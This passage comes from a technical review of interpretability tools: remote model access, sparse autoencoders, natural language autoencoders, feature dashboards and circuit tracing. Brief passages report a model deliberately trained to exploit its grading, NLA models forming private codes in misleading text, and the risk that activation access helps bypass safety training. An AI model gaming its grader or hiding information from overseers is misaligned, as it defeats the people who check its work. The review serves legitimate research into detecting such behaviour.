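Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a dedicated machine on OPT, an older family of models. The task was again to patch one batch of 32 prompts, and both setups had four H100 GPUs.

| Model size | Dedicated machine: load | Dedicated machine: patch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6 s | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 0.54 s |
| 1.3 billion | 1.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.4 s | 0.63 s |
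| 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.26 s | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| 66 billion | 23.7 s | 1.89 s | 0.4 s | 2.74 s |

The paper concludes that remote execution is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and up. All of the gain came from not having to load the weights, as the patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size. When loading and patching are counted together, NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.0 seconds compared with 1.3 seconds.

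Communication added a roughly constant 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per batch for models with up to 30 billion parameters, and 0.85 seconds for a model with 66 billion.

So the test mostly measures how long it takes to get a first plot, and NDIF's advantage shrinks with every further batch. With the 66-billion-parameter model, someone who keeps the model loaded on a dedicated machine would catch up after about 27 batches. Based on the paper's times for Llama-3.1-8B, the previous section's sweep of 16,000 batches on that model would take about an hour and a half on the dedicated machine and nearly four and a half hours on NDIF. Sending many batches in one session should narrow the gap. The difference matters little to a researcher without such a machine, who would otherwise have to study a smaller model or rent GPUs.

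The second comparison was with Petals, which splits a model's layers among volunteers' computers. Petals protects its users from one another by keeping each researcher's code on that researcher's computer. To patch an activation, the researcher downloads the vectors between two layers, changes them and uploads them again.

For ordinary text prediction, NDIF and Petals were about equally fast. For patching, NDIF was much faster, because it could calculate the logit difference on the server and return only a few numbers. For 32 short prompts on a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors after one layer come to nearly 4 megabytes, which would take about 0.06 seconds to send in each direction at the test connection's speed of about 60 megabytes per second. A home connection would be far slower, and longer prompts or more patches would multiply the transfer time. Both systems ran as private installations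 on a single-GPU server, so the test is weak evidence about the speed of a real Petals network, where the volunteers' computers also have to send vectors to one another.

Neither comparison had other people competing for the server. A separate test simulated between 1 and 100 users, each asking for one layer's output from Llama-3.1-8B. The typical wait grew roughly in line with the number of users and became less predictable, because users shared the loaded model but took turns running it. The team planned to combine several users' requests into one run, which would use the GPUs better.

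### Using NDIF in 2026

By April 2026 the service was open and free. NDIF's *Get Started* page offers an API key and lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 along with DeepSeek-R1 models. A copy of NDIF's home page marks the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means the two largest take longer to become available. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so a researcher who wants a recent open-weight model may have to run it elsewhere.

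*Get Started* says that all the models are open for public use, but accounts are restricted. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the government-funded computers are for research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for another tool, lmprobe, says that access is for US-based users only. Anyone else can still install NDIF's free software on their own GPUs.

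There is less evidence about reliability than about speed. NNsight's release notes for January 2026 list a new display that shows whether a remote job is queued, running or finished, and how long it has been in each state. The same release fixed a fault that could cause errors when checking whether a model was available. Both changes are useful, but neither shows how often jobs fail or how long the queue is on a busy day. For someone with a paper deadline, it is worth checking NDIF's status page and testing a small job before depending on the service.

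### NNsight goes back to running real code

NNsight no longer works quite as the 2024 paper describes. According to NNsight's guide for AI agents, the newer design runs the code inside the `trace` block as normal Python in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer. The model then pauses while the thread reads or changes the value.

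This makes experiments easier to write and debug. A researcher can print an activation's shape or use an ordinary `if` statement that depends on its value, because the value exists when that line runs. *vLLM-Lens* describes the older graph approach as hard to debug.

The new design requires code to request layers in the order the model runs them, whereas the old version could sort the requests itself. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 will fail or get stuck, because the model has already passed layer 2. If a researcher writes an open-ended loop over the tokens that a model generates, NNsight skips any code after the loop and gives only a warning. According to the current package page, for NNsight 0.8.4, users should write interventions in the order they happen and give such loops a fixed length.

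The change also weakens the 2024 argument that sharing is safe, which relied on the server receiving a graph of known operations. A service that accepts ordinary Python needs other safeguards, such as isolating each job and limiting what the code can call.

### Interpretability inside fast inference engines

Even when researchers have enough GPUs, tools built on Hugging Face's library generate text slowly, while fast inference engines such as vLLM don't give access to the model's activations. Several projects now add interpretability features to these engines. NNsight rebuilt its vLLM support in December 2025 so that it works when a model's layers are split across GPUs.

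vLLM-Lens, whose code is in a UK government repository, is a plug-in for the same engine. A researcher adds an instruction to a normal request, such as "return the residual stream" or "add this vector to it". The plug-in looks up which rows of vLLM's mixed batch belong to which request and changes only those. When several GPUs split a layer between them, each ends up with the same complete residual stream, so the plug-in needs to save it from only one. Changes have to go to all of them, or the copies would no longer match.

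The announcement reports a test in which OPT-30B generated 1,000 answers while the software saved the residual stream at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8 times faster than plain Hugging Face code, 11 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no activations saved. These gaps are much larger than in the previous section's comparison of libraries, probably because that test ran patching on fixed prompts, while this one generated text, which vLLM is built to do quickly.

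The developers ran the test themselves, on the computer cluster for which they had tuned their tool, and they say this may have biased the results. They also tested an unreleased version of NNsight, which matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Lens may therefore soon lose its lead over NNsight, at least on small setups.

The results on very large models are harder to match. The developers ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) over 371 conversations. With Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, the run took under four and a half minutes on four machines with four H100s each. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's weights would need 2,000 GB, more than those sixteen GPUs can hold, so the test must have used lower-precision weights.

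For now, vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. That is enough for probes and steering (adding a vector to push the model's behaviour in some direction), but not for patching single attention heads, which was needed to find the circuit for Mary and John. Researchers who need to patch heads have to add the hooks themselves or use a slower tool.

### Proprietary models remain closed

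None of these tools lets an outsider examine the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini. NDIF can host only models whose weights its team can obtain. Anthropic's researchers have been able to do this kind of work on its models since at least 2021, so outsiders are limited more by a lack of permission than by the technology.

Bau proposes that companies or trusted third parties host closed models behind an interface like NNsight's, so that researchers could run experiments without holding the weights. To prevent theft, the host would limit how much data leaves the server. Legitimate experiments mostly need small results, such as a logit difference, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits. If the host let out 1 GB a day in total, copying the weights would take more than five years.

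A daily cap on data protects a model's weights better than it protects the company's other secrets. A few well-chosen activations would fit easily within the cap and could reveal something about how the company trained the model. Access that lets researchers change activations could also help someone get around the model's safety training, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that their tools could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Besides capping data, a company would have to decide which experiments to allow and which users to trust.

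## Training sparse autoencoders and sharing the results

The tools described so far give researchers access to activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can then try to label those features. Training a good SAE takes far more data and computing than a patching experiment, so researchers often load one that somebody else has trained.

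### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with n entries. An SAE has M features, where M is much larger than n, and works in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, and b_enc adds a constant to each feature's score. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero. In the simplest version, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, f, contains the strength of each of the M features.

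The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, written d_i, and b_dec is a constant vector. The rebuilt activation x̂ is b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ⋯. Most of the strengths f_i are zero, so only a few directions contribute.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one, averaged over many activations:

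L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that adds up the feature strengths, each multiplied by ‖d_i‖, the length of the feature's direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without ‖d_i‖, training could reduce the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the second term with λ times the number of active features, which makes the trade-off easier to see. For example, an activation might be (3, 1), with two features that point along the two axes and no constants.

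| Features used | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the weak penalty, the loss is lowest when the SAE uses both features and reconstructs the activation exactly. With the strong penalty, including the second feature would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error, so the SAE drops it, leaving an error of 1. The right λ depends on whether the researcher prefers a description with fewer features or a more accurate one.

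At λ = 2, the older penalty also drops the second feature, but it sets the first to 2 instead of 3 because the penalty increases with a feature's strength. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this with an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. Another popular design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and zeroes the rest.

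### What a dictionary leaves out

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

A bigger dictionary usually gives a better reconstruction at the same sparsity, but with diminishing returns. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features (roughly 12 million, compared with 1 million). Some of the gain may also come from splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones without covering anything new.

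Explained variance weights all errors equally, though some affect the model's predictions much more than others. Lieberum and colleagues therefore also replaced x with x̂ while the model ran and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. SAEs on the residual stream worsened predictions more than SAEs on the output of a single MLP or attention block, even though they explained a similar share of the variance. Everything that later layers receive passes through the residual stream, so Lieberum and colleagues suggest that even a small error there can make predictions much worse.

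Neither measure says whether the features match concepts the model uses. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers had not agreed on a reliable test of quality, and Google's team repeated the sentence in its next paper a year later. (A later section covers the benchmarks that try to supply one.)

### Collecting the activations

For most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues ran the model over 8 billion tokens of text and saved the activations. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, or about 14 KB at four bytes per entry. Saving 8 billion activations from one location in one layer therefore takes about 115 TB.

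They kept the activations on disk because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the model again. This suited them because they expected to retrain many times with different values of λ. A researcher who already knows the settings, or who has little disk space, is better off computing activations during training.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Activations from the same document resemble one another. An SAE trained on them in their original order might get thousands from a legal contract and then thousands from a recipe, and it could learn patterns that exist only because of the order. So the data needs to be shuffled, which is trivial only when it fits in memory.

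Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling data became a bottleneck. The team's first method split the work into K jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its own 1/K of the shuffled result. The engineers chose this method because they could write it quickly, but the shuffle eventually took hours, and then days. By the time of the team's 2023 paper on a small model, the dataset had 100 billion data points of 1 KB each, or 100 TB.

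Suppose each job can hold 100 GB, the figure in Anthropic's own example. The first method then needs 1,000 jobs, and each reads all 100 TB, for a total of 100 PB of reading. The replacement works in passes:

1. The 1,000 jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it and write it out as 100 files of 1 GB. The first file from every job belongs to the first hundredth of the final order, the second file to the second hundredth, and so on. This gives 100 groups of 1 TB, each still in need of shuffling.
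2. Ten jobs do the same to each 1 TB group, which leaves groups of 10 GB.
3. A 10 GB group fits in memory, so a single job can load it, shuffle it and write the final result.

Each pass reads the data once, so three passes read about 300 TB, less than 1/300 of the old method's total. (Anthropic doesn't give either total; both are calculated from figures in its post.) The new method also writes the data three times instead of once, but this barely offsets the reduction in reading.

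Anthropic concedes that its shuffling method is not novel and that the team adapted it from another company's blog. The post is also meant to recruit engineers, so Anthropic had good reason to stress how much engineering matters. Still, the delay it describes is concrete, and the team says it no longer had to think about shuffling once the new method was running.

Lieberum and colleagues at Google shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million, which for Gemma 2 9B meant 14 GB at a time. They suspected that a perfect shuffle wouldn't have helped much, but they hadn't checked systematically. If they are right, a smaller group can skip the multi-pass procedure.

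### Training and packaging

SAEs are shallow, so each training step is quick, and the hard part is supplying data fast enough. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, processing each batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. To train one SAE on the 9B model without waiting for data, the team had to read more than 1 GiB from disk every second. It wanted to train several at once, so it set up servers that read each activation once and sent it to all the training jobs that needed it.

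Developers also have to make trained autoencoders easy to use before releasing them. Raw activations differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues rescaled them during training, which let the same settings work throughout the model. They then built the rescaling into the finished weights so that users can feed in ordinary activations. They also found that running the autoencoders at 16-bit precision, which halves the memory needed, made a negligible difference.

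### SAELens and similar libraries

SAELens, an open-source Python library, lets people without an engineering team run this pipeline. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as the library's maintainers. The user fills in a configuration with the model, layer, dictionary size, penalty and other settings. The library then collects activations, trains the SAE, logs its progress and saves checkpoints. SAELens' *Training SAEs* gives ReLU with the older penalty as the default and TopK as an alternative. Version 6 separated the training code from the code that handles language models, so people can also train SAEs on vision models.

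Other libraries make different compromises. One trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B with a single command on eight GPUs, using less than 48 GB of memory on each. It saves memory by loading the model in 8-bit precision, so the SAEs learn from slightly altered activations.

The maintainers of SAELens expect most people to use it for loading SAEs, which takes one line:

```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release=collection, sae_id=dictionary)
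features = sae.encode(activations)
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
```

Here `collection` is the name of a published set of SAEs, and `dictionary` picks one by layer, width and version. The documentation's example loads the "canonical" version of an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Any access library can supply the activations, provided they come from the location the SAE was trained on. Like a misplaced hook, feeding a layer-12 SAE vectors from layer 11 raises no error, but the resulting features are meaningless.

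Version 6 also changed what the loading function returns. The snippet on Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* still unpacks three values, while the current documentation assigns one. Old code is worth checking against the installed version.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind has published the most comprehensive collections of SAEs for open-weight models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second collection, which Google released in December 2025.

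| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All |
| Locations in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same, plus transcoders |
| Features per dictionary | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Chat models | Three layers of 9B | A counterpart for every dictionary |
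| Stored activations | About 20 PiB (22 PB) | About 110 PB |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The first collection has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that producing it took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. For the second, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the amount of stored data and the parameter count but no comparable figure for computing. Both collections are licensed for reuse with credit.

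For the first collection, the team trained the chat-model dictionaries on ordinary documents with chat formatting around them. McDougall and colleagues instead had the chat models answer real users' prompts and continued training the base-model dictionaries on those conversations, a change that matters for safety research.

The second collection also has models that cover several layers at once. A feature can spread over many layers, and an SAE that covers a single layer captures only part of it. The multi-layer models need a lot of compute, which in a simple implementation grows with the square of the number of layers. Google trained the full version, called a cross-layer transcoder, only for the two smallest language models. For every size, it trained a version that covers four layers and needs less compute. The next section explains how researchers use these models.

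Users who download a trained SAE don't have to store and shuffle activations or search for a workable λ. A 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B has just under a billion parameters and takes up about 4 GB at 32-bit precision, compared with 115 TB for the activations used to train it. The SAE and the model fit together on a single large GPU. Users still have to work out what the features mean, though feature dashboards help.

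SAEs cover other open-weight models less thoroughly. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced additions to Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring features. The additions included SAEs for four sizes of Qwen 3, three of Qwen 3.5 and one of Olmo 3, each for one layer near the middle of the model. Researchers can use these to read features or steer with them, but not to follow a computation from layer to layer.

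Google's commitment is also limited. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the Google DeepMind team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The team released the second collection anyway, hoping others would use it to study more complex behaviour.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE produces numbered features that somebody has to label afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's dictionary of features with English descriptions. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, is a pair of language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

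If h is the activation, z the description and AR the reconstructor, training minimises

‖h − AR(z)‖²

Gradients can't pass through sampled text, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude passages of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. After this initial training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60 and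 80%.

Anthropic released the training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open-weight models, including one layer each of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the Gemma NLA, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Others have already used the recipe, including ceselder, who reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that variance explained rose from 53% to about 78% in 800 training steps.

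NLAs take much more memory and computation to run than SAEs. kitft's *NLA Models*, the Hugging Face page that hosts Anthropic's pairs, lists the Llama verbalizer at 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor at 47 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, the two need 236 GB of memory on top of the 140 GB for Llama itself. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Neuronpedia runs the Gemma and Llama pairs for people without the hardware, with a default limit that works out to 1,920 tokens explained per hour.

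The descriptions contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the writer's native language in a set of English essays by native speakers of nine languages. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself.

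But the descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage never mentions. A good reconstruction score doesn't rule this out, because it measures the description as a whole. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a worse problem in an artificial setting where the truth was known. The two models consistently developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that the reconstructor had learned to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not seen their own NLAs develop such codes, but they thought it likely with enough training.

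Users who have both the verbalizer and the reconstructor can at least measure how well a description reconstructs the activation. kitft says in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* that the two are meant to be used together. Yet a copy of the collection page shows 646 downloads of the Llama verbalizer and 27 of the reconstructor. Those counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that many people read the descriptions without scoring them.

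### How trained artefacts differ from code

A flaw in a trained dictionary is harder to fix than a bug in code, because somebody has to pay to train a new dictionary. When TransformerLens had the wrong constant for Llama 3.1, a maintainer corrected a few lines and everyone could install the fix. Google DeepMind says a newer training technique solved some problems found in Gemma Scope, its set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, but it applied the technique to Gemma 3, so researchers studying Gemma 2 still have the old dictionaries.

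Trained artefacts are also tied to a model. An architecture adapter works for every model built to the same design, while Gemma Scope 2 had to start again with new activations because Gemma 3 had different weights. Closely related models are an exception. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained for that version, at least when judged by the effect on the model's predictions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of their model. In a more speculative test on only 45 features, *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* fitted a map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's and got plausible descriptions of Qwen features from Gemma's NLA.

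Users also inherit the makers' choices, some of which are hard to notice. Lieberum and colleagues trained on mostly English text, which they think is why their SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. A researcher who finds no clear feature for some German legal concept can't tell whether the concept is missing from Gemma or only from the SAE. The loading example above also includes a choice made for the user, because it loads the version labelled "canonical" from several with different sparsity.

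The choice of layer may matter most for NLAs. Anthropic's team deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in its grading, then tested NLAs on it. Descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned this motive, but those from one two-thirds of the way through did not. The released Gemma and Llama pairs read layers 41 of 62 and 53 of 80, both about two-thirds of the way through. The result may not carry over to those models, but finding no sign of a hidden motive at those layers is weak evidence that there is none. The descriptions also keep the style of Claude's summaries, which are short paragraphs with topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

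Several papers that rely on the same dictionary can repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma Scope 2 partly addresses this because, for some layers, Google trained the same dictionary more than once from different random starting points. A researcher can look for a feature in each copy, and in dictionaries of other sizes, before claiming that it belongs to the model.

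## Browsing features and tracing circuits

To label a feature from a sparse autoencoder, somebody has to look at text that activates it. A feature dashboard puts that text on one page, with each token shaded by how strongly the feature activates on it. The dashboard usually also lists the tokens that the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce next.

### Making a dashboard

A feature's strongest examples can be misleading on their own. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responded to the name of the basketball player Michael Jordan but more strongly to the word "synergy", so a page of top examples might never have shown Jordan. Anthropic's dashboards therefore include random examples of a feature's activity along with the strongest ones.

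Anthropic's 2024 account of its engineering problems describes how the team built dashboards for millions of features from 100 million tokens of text. The work had outgrown a single job, so the engineers split it up:

1. Each job takes a slice of the text and a slice of the features. For each feature, it keeps the K tokens with the strongest response and 10 × K random tokens on which the feature is active.
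2. A second set of jobs merges the lists for each feature. Any token among the K strongest overall must also be among the K strongest in its own slice, so the merged list misses none of them.
3. Further jobs fetch the activations around each example and calculate how the feature responds to the neighbouring words.
4. The same jobs write the results in a format that the website can display.

The third step caused trouble because each job originally handled a group of features and loaded the activations for their examples, which were scattered at random through the dataset. If K is 20, a feature has 220 examples, on average about 450,000 tokens apart. A job with 1,000 features then has to load a passage every 450 tokens or so, which means every job goes through nearly the whole dataset.

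The engineers fixed this with an extra pass organised by dataset. Each job reads one slice of the activations and copies the data needed for each group of features into a separate file. Later jobs open only the files for their own features. As with the team's improved shuffle, the gain comes from reading the data in order and sorting it along the way.

### Neuronpedia

Researchers who don't want to build such a pipeline can use Neuronpedia. Every feature on the site has its own web address, which identifies the model, the dictionary and the feature's number, so a paper can link directly to its evidence. For example, the page for feature 25934 in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B lists the label 'mentions of "engine" related terms or concepts' as generated by GPT-4o mini.

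Visitors can search for features, test them on their own text and steer a model with them, all without a GPU. Scripts can do the same through a programming interface, which received a record 100,000 calls a day in June 2025. A single script can make thousands of calls, so the call count is a poor measure of how many researchers use the interface.

When Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025, it held more than 4 TB of data on 11 models, including over 60 million features and 50 million explanations, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). Its home page now advertises more than 5 TB. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models. By June 2026, the site was running more than 20 models for live experiments.

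Fifty million explanations are too many to write by hand, so language models write nearly all of them, and the explanations depend on the evidence the models are given. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B. The site's older method mostly showed the labelling model the tokens on which a feature was most active, and the model described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. A newer method also shows the tokens that the feature promotes. For this feature, those tokens were all cities, and the new label was "cities".

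In the second example, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled the feature "citation numbers" under the old method. The new method lists the token immediately after each strong response. That token was always "8", so the new label is "say 8". Lin expects the new method to do worse on subtle patterns that run through long passages, though he had not yet found a case.

### Replacing the MLPs

A dashboard covers one feature at a time. Circuit tracing tries to show how features combine to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with this prompt:

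> Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is

The model answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

An SAE can't settle this easily. It describes the vectors going into and out of an MLP, but the calculation between them is still a tangle of neurons. A transcoder imitates that calculation with sparse features, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

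a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the feature strengths, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the MLP's output. An ordinary transcoder has only the k = ℓ term.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than ordinary transcoders. For one analogy about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the real model passes the information along in stages, the graph omits those stages.

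Ameisen and colleagues tested a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features in an 18-layer model. When it replaced every MLP, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. It adds error nodes to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong, and it copies the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. Its output matches the original's exactly, but the error nodes would produce that match even with a bad transcoder, so it isn't evidence that the features explain anything.

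### Measuring influence and pruning the graph

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between the two, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature. Its edge is 2. If another feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.4, the "Texas" feature's total input is 3, and "Dallas" supplied two-thirds of it. (These numbers are made up.)

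Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software has to decide which ones matter to the answer. It ignores the signs and turns the edges into each node into shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along every path and adds up the paths. If P is the matrix of shares, the total influence is

B = P + P² + P³ + ⋯ = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

For instance, if "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "Austin", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 on "Austin" by that route. The software keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence and drops the rest. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different cut-offs on a graph for one acronym:

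| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned parts. The default setting produces a graph that a person can understand, but leaves about 30% of that input unaccounted for.

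### Grouping the features and testing the Dallas circuit

Next, a researcher reads the dashboards of the remaining features and groups those that play the same role on this prompt. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce manual grouping.

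In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and joins the first at "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a memorised association.

To test whether this description of the replacement model also holds for the real one, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. In the most specific test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Memorising only the link between Dallas and Austin would not explain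 that answer.

Anyone can try a version of this on an open-weight model. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the "capital" step on Neuronpedia and got "Texas", then suppressed the "Texas" step and got "Albany", the capital of New York. He calls these results strong evidence but not proof.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which makes the Dallas result more convincing. But other choices make the tests easier to pass. The researchers set features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and they typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Some agreement with the graph is also guaranteed, because the procedure holds activations fixed before the end of that range, and direct effects there have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues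 therefore give most weight to the effect on the model's output.

In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the real model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

### Error nodes, fixed attention and hours of reading

An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request written with scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

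Fixed attention patterns leave a different gap, because the graph shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended to that position. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally" because an attention head retrieves what followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but omits the match between the two "Aunts" that directed the head there. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

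Somebody then has to read the graph. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases came from that quarter. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. Computing the graph is quick by comparison, so faster software would hardly shorten the work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion, after limiting the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features.

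### The open-source circuit-tracer

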